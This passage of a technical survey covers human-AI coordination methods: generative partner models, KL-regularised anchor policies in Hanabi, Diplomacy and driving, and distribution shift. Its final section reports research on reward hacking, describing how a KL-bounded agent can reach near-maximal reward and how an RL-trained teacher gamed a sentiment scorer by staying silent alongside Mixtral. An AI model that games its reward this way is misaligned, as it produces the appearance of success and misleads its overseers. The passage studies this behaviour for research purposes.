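An outside group later tested GAMMA with simulated partners and found a similar but less uniform benefit. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) used a harder version of Overcooked, with two recipes and time limits on orders. It compared cooperators trained with a GAMMA model of a population to cooperators trained with the population itself. GAMMA did better in eight of twelve combinations of kitchen and population. When the population consisted of fictitious co-play agents, GAMMA raised the score by 44% in the Open kitchen and 47% in the Hallway kitchen. When the population came from the same procedure as the test partners, those gains fell to 22% and 13%, and in a ring-shaped kitchen cooperators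 trained with GAMMA scored 388, while those trained with the population itself scored 640. A generative model appears to help most when the original population differs from the partners the cooperator will meet.

GAMMA also did worse with all three populations in that study's Forced Coordination kitchen. The researchers suspect that many of the generated partners were incompetent. Neither player can score alone in this kitchen, so a cooperator paired with an incompetent partner gets no reward and learns little.

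All of these results concern new partners in a known kitchen. Like the older population methods, GAMMA fits a separate partner model to each layout. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that five methods that train in a single kitchen all failed when tested on 100 unfamiliar layouts. GAMMA was not among the five, but nothing in its training prepares it for a new kitchen either.

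### Whether the model goes beyond its data

A generative model can produce an unlimited number of partners, and Liang and colleagues describe GAMMA as a way to sample infinitely many "human-like" ones. These partners can still cover a limited range of behaviour, just as there are infinitely many numbers between 0 and 1, so an unlimited supply doesn't show that the model goes beyond the data it learned from.

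The model can interpolate, producing behaviour that lies between recorded examples. Suppose one recorded agent always carries onions around Counter Circuit and another always passes them over the counter. A z halfway between theirs might produce a cook who passes onions when the other player is waiting and carries them otherwise. Neither recorded agent plays this way, so practising with this new partner could be useful, but everything it does is something a recorded agent did in some situation.

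Interpolation can also produce partners who don't behave like any real person. For example, the decoder may produce a cook who keeps reversing direction when it interpolates between one who always circles clockwise and one who always circles anticlockwise. The KL penalty encourages nearby values of z to give similar behaviour, but it doesn't ensure that a person would behave that way.

A strategy absent from the data is a harder test. In Multi-Strategy Counter, none of the agents in the CoMeDi population learned to use tomatoes. Liang and colleagues explain that an onion cook and a tomato cook working together can fill a pot with a mixture that makes the game unrecoverable, and CoMeDi's training method avoids putting two such agents in the same population. When they trained GAMMA on games between these agents, it never learned a tomato strategy either. The cooperator trained with GAMMA scored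 an average of 35 with people, compared with 27 for the one trained directly with the agents.

The other results make it fairly clear that the cause was a strategy missing from the population, which GAMMA could not supply. In the same kitchen, GAMMA averaged 88 with the MEP population, so the kitchen was not too hard for the method. In Counter Circuit, which has no tomatoes, GAMMA improved the CoMeDi cooperator from 57 to 72, so the method could use that population. GAMMA could not add the missing strategy because its decoder is trained to predict recorded moves. If no recorded player ever fetches a tomato, training pushes the probability of fetching one towards zero, whatever the value of z. A sampled partner might occasionally pick up a tomato by mistake, but that would not amount to a strategy.

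Chaudhary and colleagues show the same limit in a game small enough to inspect completely. One player picks a row of a table, the other picks a column, and both receive the reward in the chosen cell. They trained an autoencoder on four policies for this game, with a z of two numbers. When they varied z and plotted the decoder's behaviour, only the four original policies appeared. With so few policies and a single move per game, there was little room for useful mixtures, so the result doesn't rule out richer interpolation in Overcooked. Chaudhary and colleagues consider the limit an advantage in GOAT, their method for finding difficult training partners, because a frozen model that learned only from cooperative games should be unable to produce a saboteur. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, which also builds its partners with a variational autoencoder,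 describes the limit as a drawback, since the resulting agent can only be expected to handle new teammates who behave like those in the data.

If the model adds no new strategies, its large improvement to the MEP cooperator could have two explanations. Intermediate partners may fill real gaps between a limited number of agents. Or the decoder may copy those agents imperfectly, and its mistakes would lead the cooperator into a wider range of situations, which Gessler and colleagues found helpful in itself. The study with people can't separate the two explanations. One way to do so would be to train a cooperator with the same decoder but draw z only from the values that the encoder gives to the original agents. This would keep the copying errors and remove most of the interpolation.

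### What the coverage plot can show

Liang and colleagues also support GAMMA with a two-dimensional plot of the z values they get by encoding games played by people and by simulated agents. Based on this plot, they suggest that simulated populations may not cover the range of human play, and that a generative model covers more of it.

The plot uses t-SNE to reduce the sixteen numbers to two dimensions. t-SNE keeps close neighbours in the original space close on the page, which makes it useful for spotting separation. If human games form a group of their own, with few simulated games among them, the encoder has detected a consistent difference between the two. That is a good reason to suspect that a cooperator trained only on the simulated agents will meet unfamiliar behaviour when it plays with people.

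The plot is a poor guide to the size of the difference. To keep neighbours together, t-SNE stretches crowded regions and compresses sparse ones, so neither the area of a cluster nor the gap between two clusters has a fixed meaning. A population that takes up twice as much of the plot does not necessarily cover twice as much behaviour. The arrangement also varies with the technique's settings and random starting point.

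The encoder also can only register differences that it learned to represent. An encoder trained on onion soup will still give a tomato game some value of z, which may fall among the onion games. The tomato player would then look well covered on the plot, even though no partner sampled from that region would make tomato soup. A more direct check would be to measure how much probability the decoder gives to the moves in human games held out of training. If a person's strategy is missing from the model, the decoder would predict a run of their moves badly.

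## Keeping the agent's own behaviour close to human behaviour

Behaviour cloning and GAMMA both provide partners for the cooperator to train with, but neither limits how far the cooperator's own behaviour can depart from human behaviour. An anchor policy does, because training penalises the cooperator for moving away from it.

### The penalty and its solution

Consider a single decision. Let Q(a) be the total reward the agent can expect after action a, h(a) the probability that the human-like anchor takes that action, and π(a) the probability that the agent does. The aim is to find the policy π that maximises

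Σₐ π(a)Q(a) − λ · KL(π ‖ h),

where KL(π ‖ h) is the sum of π(a)·log(π(a)/h(a)) over the actions. The number λ is the price of one unit of divergence, in units of reward.

This problem has an exact solution. Define P(a) = h(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ)/Z, where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives Q(a) = λ(log P(a) − log h(a) + log Z). Put this in place of Q(a) in the objective, and the log h(a) terms cancel, leaving

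λ log Z − λ · KL(π ‖ P).

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals P, so the best policy is P, which takes each action with a probability proportional to h(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ). The posterior that Korbak and Perez derived for language models has the same form.

If the anchor chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01, and those actions are worth 10, 11 and 13 points respectively, then the most human-like action is worth the least.

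| λ | Action worth 10 | Action worth 11 | Action worth 13 | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor alone | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 10.22 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 10.24 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 10.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 13.00 |

At λ = 10 the agent plays almost exactly like the anchor. The action that people choose one time in a hundred becomes the most likely of the three once λ falls below about 0.68, and at λ = 0.1 the agent almost always takes it. The agent never takes an action that the anchor never takes, however valuable that action is. The effect of λ depends on the size of the rewards, so a λ of 1 is moderate in Hanabi, where scores run to 25, and very large in a game scored from 0 to 1.

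The penalty can prevent the kind of overfitting in the earlier Hanabi example, where a clone happened to respond slightly better to a strange hint than to the usual one. If a successful play is worth one point, the strange hint gains 0.05 points with the clone. Suppose people give the usual hint 60% of the time and the strange one once in 10,000. With λ = 0.1, the penalty favours the usual hint by 0.1 × ln(6,000), or about 0.87 points, which outweighs the false gain. But the penalty would be just as large for a strange hint that really was better.

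### Why the direction of the divergence matters

Some researchers use KL(π ‖ h), which weights each action by how often the agent takes it, so it is large when the agent does things that people rarely do. Others use KL(h ‖ π), which weights each action by how often people take it, so it is large when the agent leaves out things that people do.

With the reverse divergence, the best policy for a single decision is π(a) = λh(a)/(ν − Q(a)), where ν is the constant above the highest Q(a) that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the example with three actions, this gives almost the same probabilities as KL(π ‖ h) at λ = 10. At λ = 1 it gives 0.27, 0.09 and 0.64, so the agent takes the rare action nearly two thirds of the time, compared with 13% under KL(π ‖ h). At λ = 0.1 it gives 0.03, 0.01 and 0.96, so even this weak penalty leaves some probability on each action that humans take.

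KL(π ‖ h) is therefore the more natural choice for a teammate that should avoid baffling people. It also lets the agent settle on one of several human habits. If half of all cooks go clockwise round a kitchen and half go anticlockwise, an agent that always goes clockwise incurs a penalty of λ log 2 when it chooses a direction. Under KL(h ‖ π), the penalty would be infinite.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, chose KL(π ‖ h) mainly because it simplified the theory and the programming, and they report that the exact form had not mattered much in their applications. That is plausible when the penalty is strong, because the two directions of the KL divergence are then nearly equal, but it is less safe to assume when the penalty is weak.

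### Search that stays near human play

Jacob and colleagues introduced this kind of penalty for search, in which a program simulates the consequences of possible moves before choosing one. Their method, piKL, was partly an answer to the weakness of clones, since a clone that only predicts the next move doesn't plan ahead the way strong players do.

If clones lack planning, adding some search should make them both stronger and better at predicting people. In chess, a clone of players rated around 1900 predicted such players' moves 53.2% of the time, and adding search anchored to the clone raised this to 54.3%. In Go, search raised accuracy from 57.8% to 58.5%. These gains are small, but the versions with search also beat the plain clones in most games, so search made the clones stronger without making them less human-like.

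The results in two-player Hanabi show more of the trade-off. Jacob and colleagues trained a clone on games from BoardGameArena and used it as the anchor, as the model of the partner, and to play out the rest of each simulated game. The table gives the share of human moves that the agent's top choice matched, and the average score when both players searched and always took their top choice.

| λ | Human moves matched | Score |
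|---|---|---|
| 0 (no anchor) | 25% | 19.98 |
| 0.5 | 56% | 23.72 |
| 1 | 60% | 23.39 |
| 2 | 62% | 22.93 |
| Clone without search | 64% | 19.72 |

A mild anchor more than doubled the agent's match with human moves and raised the score by nearly four points. At λ = 10, the agent predicted human moves about as well as the clone did and still scored 21.98.

Restricting the agent improves its score, probably because each player's search assumes the partner will play like the clone. When both players search without an anchor, both depart from the clone, and the assumption fails. Two such players scored lower than one of them paired with the plain clone, a pairing that averaged 22.78. With λ = 0.5, two searchers scored higher than one searcher paired with the clone. The anchor made each player's model of the other more accurate, which should also help with people if they play roughly like the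 clone, but these scores come from programs playing with each other, so they don't test that.

### Diplomacy, where partners are also rivals

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Everyone reveals their orders at the same time, and a unit can support another player's move. Players usually need one another's help to make progress, but only one can win outright. In the "no-press" version, they cannot talk and have to signal through their moves. The game is only partly cooperative, so an agent can score well by outmanoeuvring people as well as by working with them.

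*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) brought the anchor into self-play training. At each turn of a training game, every player chooses its move by regularised search with a human clone as the anchor, and the agent's networks learn from the results. The program draws each player's λ from a distribution rather than fixing it. The higher a player's λ, the more closely it follows human habits and the less it plays for the score. The resulting agents, two versions of Diplodocus, assume that the other players' λ values come from this distribution but use a low λ for their own moves.

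After the first turn, that λ is 0.0001 in a game scored from 0 to 1. A move that the clone makes a hundred times less often than another needs an advantage of only about 0.0005 to overcome the penalty. The anchor therefore does little more than break ties between the agent's own moves, so most of the human influence must come from training and from how the agent expects others to play.

Starting from a clone and then training without an anchor worked less well. The agent DNVI began with networks trained on human games, but its play became less human during self-play. In games among a mixed pool of AI agents, it scored 15%, compared with 28% and 29% for the two versions of Diplodocus. An even share among seven players is about 14%.

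The agents played people in a 200-game tournament with 62 participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent, and nobody knew which player was the agent. The two versions of Diplodocus averaged scores of 27% and 26%. BRBot, an approximate best response to the clone, averaged 23%, and DORA, which learned by self-play without human data, averaged 13%. Among participants with at least five games, the two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third on a rating that corrects for the strength of opponents.

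DORA's result is good evidence that self-play alone was inadequate here. The comparison with BRBot is a better test of the anchor, because BRBot also used human data, but the tournament is inconclusive on that comparison. Each agent played 50 games, and the standard errors were about four percentage points, as large as the gap between Diplodocus-High and BRBot. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that Diplodocus clearly beat BRBot in the pool of AI agents, where BRBot scored 18%. But many agents in that pool do not play like people, so it partly tests robustness to other programs.

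In a smaller test more relevant to teamwork, three expert players reviewed tournament games without knowing which agent was which, and all three named a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

### piKL3 in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cleaner test, because the players share one score. In piKL3, Hu and colleagues use regularisation in three steps.

The first step is to build a better model of people. Hu and colleagues generated 250,000 games between two players who choose their moves by search anchored to the clone, each with a λ drawn from around 1, 2, 5 or 10. This took 42 hours on 500 graphics processors. They then trained a new network to imitate the players. The network takes the approximate λ as an input, so it can simulate players of several strengths.

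Those strengths cover a narrow range. Paired with itself, the new model averaged 21.81 points at λ = 10 and 22.66 at λ = 1. Even its weakest setting plays better than the original clone, so the method adds stronger players but doesn't simulate beginners.

The second step trains a best response to this model, while weakly favouring actions that are likely under the original clone. Training uses Q-learning, which estimates the value Q(a) of each action from experience. The agent chooses the action with the highest Q(a) + λ log h(a), where h(a) is the action's probability under the clone and λ = 0.1. An action that people take a hundred times less often than another therefore has to be worth about 0.46 points more to be chosen. When two actions have nearly equal value, the agent picks the one people take more often, but it can still pick a rarer action that is clearly better.

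In the third step, the agent searches during the game. It samples possible versions of its own hidden hand, simulates the rest of the game about 5,000 times, and compares the average scores of its legal moves. The anchor is now the best response from the second step, so the human clone influences this search only indirectly. With λ = 2, a move that the best response makes a hundred times less often than its usual choice must average about nine points more in the simulations to replace it. Such large differences arise mainly when a mistake would lose the team's last life and with it every point. The search is meant to prevent such mistakes in situations that the network did not learn to handle.

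Hu and colleagues tested piKL3 with the same 56 people as BR-BC, the unregularised best response. piKL3 averaged 17.18 points, compared with 16.73 for BR-BC and 14.54 for human experts. The two agents' scores did not differ significantly, and even the lead over the experts could be due to chance.

| Testers | Number | With BR-BC | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 2 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| Beginners | 17 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
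| Intermediate | 23 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| Experts | 14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

Without the two newcomers, piKL3's small lead over BR-BC falls from 0.45 points to about 0.1. Among the larger groups, piKL3 did better only with experts, which would make sense if the main benefit came from practising with stronger partners. But only 14 experts took part, each playing one game per agent, so this pattern should be tested in another experiment before it is treated as a finding.

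Hu and colleagues tested piKL3 and BR-BC with experts, who alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games. The experts averaged 22.23 points over 113 games with piKL3, compared with 21.21 with BR-BC (p = 0.097). They reached the perfect score of 25 in 32% of games with piKL3 and 23% with BR-BC (p = 0.058). Neither difference meets the usual threshold of 0.05. The experts knew which agent they were playing with and could learn its habits, so the trial did not measure zero-shot coordination.

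Even if the advantage is real, its source is unclear. piKL3 differs from BR-BC in its partner model, its training penalty and its use of search, and Hu and colleagues could not run enough human games to test any of these separately. Search alone can improve a Hanabi player, so the trials can't show that staying close to human play caused the gain. The method also depends on about 240,000 recorded games, and Hu and colleagues name this need for data as its main limitation.

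### Human-regularised driving

Driving is a test of whether an anchor can work with much less data. Each driver has a private destination rather than a shared team score, but everyone benefits from compatible habits. Nothing in self-play favours one side of the road over the other.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, trained a clone on 30 minutes of recorded traffic, made up of 200 nine-second scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. They then trained cars by self-play in the same scenes, using the PPO algorithm with a small added penalty based on KL(h ‖ π). They called this method human-regularised PPO, or HR-PPO.

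The only reward was 1 point for reaching the destination. The simulator removed cars that collided or left the road, but no other rule governed how they drove. In Hanabi, the score already captures what the team wants, and the anchor makes the agent compatible with its partner. In this driving task, the anchor also had to supply goals missing from the reward, such as keeping a comfortable distance. Cornelisse and Vinitsky say it is unclear whether a KL penalty can fully make up for their absence.

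The main results, a 93% success rate and a 3% collision rate, come from self-play in the 200 training scenes. A harder test used 10,000 new scenes. In one version the same policy drove every car, and in the other it drove one randomly chosen car while the others followed their recorded paths.

| Agent | Self-play: arrived / collided | With recorded traffic: arrived / collided |
|---|---|---|
| Clone | 49% / 14% | 44% / 14% |
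| PPO, self-play | 86% / 9% | 67% / 27% |
| HR-PPO, self-play | 87% / 6% | 76% / 15% |
| HR-PPO, trained with recorded traffic | 77% / 10% | 73% / 11% |

The penalty made little difference when cars drove among copies of themselves. It nearly halved collisions with recorded traffic, from 27% to 15%, as one would expect if ordinary self-play had produced incompatible habits. Cornelisse and Vinitsky emphasise that self-play also beat training directly with recorded traffic. The self-play cars did reach their destinations more often, but the cars trained with recorded traffic had fewer collisions with it.

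Recorded traffic is a limited substitute for human drivers because it cannot react. If another car enters a junction early, a person might brake, but a recorded car drives straight into it. The test also favours imitation, because the recorded drivers were responding to the person who originally drove the test car. An agent that copies that person's path and timing will find the same gaps in traffic, while one that drives safely but arrives two seconds later may not. The experiment therefore supports the claim that HR-PPO fits human driving patterns better than PPO does, but it does not show how well the agents would negotiate with a person.

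### Driving work since 2024

Later researchers have tried stronger anchors and much more self-play. *SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) replaced the small clone with a large traffic model that takes the whole scene as input, while each car being trained receives only its surroundings. It used KL(π ‖ h) and rewarded each action by log h(a), its log-probability under the traffic model.

The extra reward makes the car favour common choices even more than people do. Without the task reward, and with equal weight on the two terms, the best policy for a single decision chooses each action with probability proportional to h(a)². Human probabilities of 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01 then become about 0.95, 0.05 and almost zero. On a standard measure of how closely simulated traffic resembles real traffic, SPACeR scored 0.741, compared with 0.710 for self-play without an anchor and 0.766 for the best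 imitation model tested. The trained policy was also up to 50 times smaller than the large models, which makes it useful for simulating many cars at once.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, asked how much human data the anchor needs. They trained their cars on 20 billion steps of self-play, up from 140 million in the 2024 work, and added a penalty for crashing or leaving the road to the reward. The table shows results in 10,000 new scenes with recorded traffic. "At fault" counts collisions that the trained car caused, and "clean trips" reached the destination without colliding or leaving the road.

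| Human data for the anchor | All collisions | At fault | Left the road | Clean trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

An anchor based on 30 minutes of data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and 30 hours of data reduced them no further. But with the 30-minute anchor, cars left the road more often, and the share of clean trips hardly changed. Collisions that were not the car's fault also rose, from 0.6% to 1.3%. Some of that increase may be because anchored cars drove more slowly and recorded cars can't brake for a slower car in front. With 10 minutes of data, the anchor made the cars less successful overall.

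The anchored cars had less severe crashes. Only 2% of their at-fault collisions involved a change of speed above 15 miles per hour, compared with 23% for cars without an anchor. Cornelisse and colleagues also found that anchored cars kept a greater distance and gave way at junctions. In 200 especially difficult scenes, however, the at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%. They tested the cars with recordings and simple rule-based drivers, but not with people, and say performance on real roads remains an open question.

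Other work casts doubt on whether driving needs a human anchor. Cornelisse and colleagues cite GIGAFLOW, which learned naturalistic driving from large-scale self-play without human demonstrations. Its designers had to tune nine reward terms, so people still supplied knowledge about good driving, but as rules instead of recordings. *SHRED* (2026) also proposes self-play for mixed road users without expert demonstrations. Anchoring and pure self-play may suit different purposes. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) calls anchoring critical for simulations meant to reproduce real traffic, including its imperfections, and says large-scale self-play makes cars robust to unfamiliar drivers.

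Driving in a new city is a new task for a policy cloned from human drivers elsewhere, because the habits it learned may not fit. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) addresses this with NOMAD, which runs self-play on maps of the new city and needs no recordings of people driving there.

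## What happens when play leaves the data

Unfamiliar roads are only one of the things that can change between the records behind a human prior and the situations in which a cooperator uses it. Apart from the starting state, the probability of a recorded game is a product, over its steps, of

μ(b|h) · ρ(a|h) · P(s′|s, a, b),

where μ is the person's policy, ρ is the policy of their teammate in the recordings, h is the history so far, and P gives the chance that the game moves from state s to state s′. Any of the three factors can change.

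### Four ways to leave the data

New people change μ, while a new task changes P and usually the reward and the possible situations. As with the building with three doors, we can't predict what people will do in a new task from past frequencies alone.

Even when the people and the task stay the same, replacing ρ with the cooperator's policy π can lead the team into situations that are missing from the records. If the cooperator leaves onions on a counter that no human cook ever used, people may well have a consistent way of responding, but the data don't include it. The method always produces some shift of this kind, because a cooperator that behaved exactly like the recorded teammates would have gained nothing from training.

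Finally, people may change their habits in response to the AI. A cook who learns that the AI never gives way may start to wait for it. This counts as a change in μ if the model's only input is the current state, or as another unfamiliar history if the input also includes every earlier game the cook and the AI played together. Either way, records of people playing with other people won't contain the change.

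### How far a wrong model can mislead

A simple guarantee shows how accurate a partner model has to be. Its measure of error is the total variation distance between two distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. If a person chooses between two doors with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the model predicts 0.6 and 0.4, the distance is 0.1. The guarantee applies when the distance between the person μ and the model μ̂ is at most ε at every step, the game lasts T steps, and the total return is between 0 and Vmax.

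Now run two copies of the game side by side with the same cooperator π, one with the person and one with the model. While the two histories are identical, it is possible to draw the partners' actions jointly so that they match with probability at least 1 − ε. All other random events can be the same in both copies. The probability that the games ever diverge is therefore at most εT. If they never diverge, their returns are equal, and if they do, their returns differ by at most Vmax. So

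|V(π, μ) − V(π, μ̂)| ≤ εT·Vmax.

Let π̂ be the best response to the model and π* the best response to the person. Replacing the person with the model lowers the return of π* by at most εT·Vmax. With the model, π̂ does at least as well as π*. Replacing the model with the person then lowers the return of π̂ by at most εT·Vmax, which gives

V(π̂, μ) ≥ V(π*, μ) − 2εT·Vmax.

With T = 200 and ε = 0.001, the loss can reach 40% of the maximum. With ε = 0.01, the bound is four times the maximum, so it doesn't limit the loss. Using the exact probability of divergence, 1 − (1 − ε)^T, lowers the first figure only to 36% and leaves the second above 100%.

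An ε of 0.001 is very demanding. Estimating how often people turn left at one junction, with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, can take 250,000 recorded visits to that junction. A model can need fewer by pooling similar situations, but only if people behave similarly in them.

The bound assumes that one unexpected action can lose the team all its points. That can happen on the last life in Hanabi, but it is rare in Overcooked. If an unexpected action can change the expected score by at most c points, the same reasoning holds with c in place of Vmax. With c = 20, the value of one soup, the loss over 200 steps is at most 8 points for ε = 0.001 and 80 points for ε = 0.01.

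The greater difficulty is that ε has to hold in the situations the new team reaches, where there are no data. The proof needs only the average error over those situations, but researchers can measure the average only over recorded ones. If the model is off by 0.001 in familiar situations and by 0.5 in unfamiliar ones, and the new team spends 5% of its steps in unfamiliar ones, the true average is about 0.026. The guarantee then no longer holds, even though the model would score very well on held-out recordings. Training can also raise that 5%, because it favours policies that exploit the model's errors.

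Although a sufficiently accurate model guarantees a good best response, making a model somewhat more accurate need not produce a better cooperator. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, using simulations of motorway driving and of a robot receiving an object from a person. For each task, they fitted several models to recordings of people, scored them on standard measures of resemblance to the data, and trained a robot policy against each one. Resemblance did not consistently predict how well the policy performed, and the models' ranking changed with how the researchers represented the movements.

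Training against a different distribution of behaviour sometimes worked better than training against the one used in the test. No policy can beat an exact best response to the test distribution, so this result must come from imperfect training. One possible reason is that important events, such as near-collisions, are too rare in realistic traffic for the algorithm to learn from.

### People who respond to the agent

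People can play differently with an AI than they do with each other. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) compared the two in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other in any one round but both do better if they cooperate. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.8. When partners could keep exchanging messages, the most common strategy with a human partner was tit-for-tat (an estimated 40% of people), which copies the partner's last move. With an AI partner, tit-for-tat was absent, and 40% cooperated unconditionally, compared with 15% with a human partner.

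A model fitted to the human pairs would therefore predict much more retaliation than the AI would face. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, because tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation produce the same moves with a partner who always cooperates. Games with a more cooperative AI therefore provide less evidence of what people would do after a betrayal.

Reactions to the other agent may also be scarce in the data. *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (2024) describes a model that predicts a person's movements separately for each plan the robot might follow. The robot influenced the person in only 2,457 of the dataset's 14,000 points, about 18%. A model that ignored the robot's plan could make twice its usual error on those points, yet its average error would rise by only about 18%. Someone who looked only at the average might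 not notice that the model misses people's reactions.

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, use the term "endogenous distribution shift" for changes that an agent's own controller causes in the behaviour of others. Their robot predicts where other agents will go and keeps a safety margin based on its prediction errors in trial runs. But once the robot keeps this margin, the other agents move differently, and the errors from the trial runs no longer apply. Binny and Dixit therefore record new runs with the margin in use, recalculate it and repeat the process.

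They prove that this process settles if the rate at which the others' behaviour changes with the margin, multiplied by the rate at which the calculated margin changes with their behaviour, is less than 1. If the product is 0.5, an adjustment of 40 centimetres leads to one of at most 20, then at most 10, and so on. The proof doesn't cover products of 1 or more. In simulations with two or three agents, recalibration raised success rates by up to 9.6% compared with related methods. With people, each round would require new recordings, and the proof would apply only if they reacted to a given margin in the same way each time, which they may not do while they are still learning about the robot.

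Another approach is to train with partners that adapt. In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) used a version of Overcooked in which both cooks must settle on one of three recipes without talking. They first trained a set of partners to adapt to fixed, hand-designed policies. They then froze those partners and trained the cooperator with them, so it could learn how its choices affect what its partner does next. In a study with 25 people, this cooperator completed the task more often than the comparison agents, and participants found it more responsive.

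The method assumes that people adapt by reasoning about their partner's strategy, so someone who switches recipes out of boredom doesn't fit. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because no learning algorithm can guarantee cooperation with every possible adaptive partner, according to a proof by Loftin and Oliehoek that Biswas and colleagues cite. For example, one partner might cooperate for the rest of the game only if the agent opens with A, and another only if it opens with B. The agent can't tell them apart before its first move, so it can't guarantee cooperation with both.

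### An overconfident anchor

Anchor policies have their own problems outside the data, because the KL penalty applies in every situation the agent reaches, including those where the anchor has little data behind its predictions. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) studied this in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, using simulated robots whose actions are continuous quantities, such as the movement of a joint. Their anchor gives each action a normal distribution with mean m₀ and standard deviation σ₀. A neural network learns both from expert demonstrations.

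Ideally, σ₀ would grow as the robot moved away from the demonstrations, to reflect the lack of data. But in a task where a simulated hand opens a door, Rudner and colleagues found that the variance was fairly small along the experts' paths and close to zero elsewhere. The network was trained only to fit the demonstrations, so nothing in training kept the variance high away from them.

If the agent's own action has mean m and standard deviation s, its KL divergence from the anchor is

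log(σ₀/s) + (s² + (m − m₀)²)/(2σ₀²) − ½.

With s = 0.1 and means that differ by 0.5, the divergence is about 1.6 for σ₀ = 0.5, 12.5 for σ₀ = 0.1, and 1,297 for σ₀ = 0.01. The penalty can therefore outweigh the task reward and force the agent to copy an action that was only a guess. Rudner and colleagues also prove that the gradients, which determine how training changes the policy, grow in proportion to 1/σ₀². To check this, they fixed the anchor's mean action and changed only its variance. As the variance shrank, the penalty and gradients grew sharply, and the agent learned more slowly or got worse.

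Setting a minimum variance limits the size of the penalty, but the penalty still pushes the agent towards a poor action. Rudner and colleagues instead replace the neural network with a Gaussian process, which predicts from similar data points and becomes less certain as the distance from them grows. In the door task, they compared anchors with the same mean action but different variances. The Gaussian process led to nearly 100% success, whereas the neural-network methods, including ensembles, reached 20% at most. The gap was much smaller in a simulated running task with 15 demonstrations. With 15,000 data points, the Gaussian process also nearly quadrupled training time per epoch.

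The problem should be milder in games like Overcooked or Hanabi, where players choose from a short list of actions. If an anchor gives a necessary move a probability of one in a million instead of one in ten, the divergence for always making that move rises from 2.3 to 13.8, which is serious but far smaller than the explosion in the robot tasks. An uncertain anchor constrains behaviour only weakly, so a robot working alone is free to discover what works. The repair may also suit teamwork less well, because a cooperator would have the same freedom in the situations where it has the least information about human habits.

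### What a small divergence permits

An anchor can also be too permissive. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) considers designers who want an agent to stay close to a trusted person but can only keep it close to an imitation of that person. Even if the imitation is good, an agent can be close to it without being close to the person. If the imitation takes an action once in a thousand times and the person never takes it, the divergence of the person from the imitation is only about 0.001. An agent that copies the imitation exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person.

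The agent can also make the rare action much more common. Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how the person behaves, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and predicts with the weighted average. One hypothesis may fit all the data, while a second makes the same predictions until some event E that has never happened, and then predicts that the person will do whatever earns the agent the most reward. Both hypotheses fit the data recorded so far equally well.

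If the second hypothesis takes 20 more bits to write down than the first, it has about a millionth of the weight. The imitator then assigns the reward-seeking behaviour at least roughly a millionth of the probability that the second hypothesis assigns it. An agent that adopts this behaviour after E therefore has a divergence of at most about ln(1,000,000), or 14 nats (the unit for values calculated with natural logarithms). This limit covers the agent's entire future behaviour, so nearly all the divergence comes when the agent changes course.

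Cohen and colleagues' Theorem 1 shows that after any unprecedented event E, some policy earns nearly the highest possible reward while its divergence from the imitator stays below a fixed constant plus the lengths of three programs, up to a unit-conversion factor. One program describes the reward, one describes E, and one computes a number that combines the target reward with the imitator's probability for the history so far. The bound does not depend on the person's actual character. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events unprecedented, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly.

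The theorem concerns an imitator that no computer could run, and it matters in practice only if near-maximal reward is harmful. In a cooperative game, people want the team to score highly, so they would welcome a policy that nearly maximised the true score. But training often maximises the score with a simulated partner, and a policy can raise that score by exploiting errors in the simulation.

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real language model, Mixtral. They trained an agent to write a teacher's lines in a conversation while Mixtral wrote the student's. A separate program scored how positive the student's replies sounded, and that score was the agent's reward. They capped the agent's total divergence from Mixtral at 10 nats per conversation in some runs and 20 in others.

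At a divergence of 20 nats from Mixtral, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and the scoring program rated each empty reply as neutral, worth half of the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences, after which Mixtral itself predicted more silence. At 10 nats, the teacher also tended towards silence, but less reliably. Another language model, judging pairs of transcripts, preferred plain Mixtral to the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time and to the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time.

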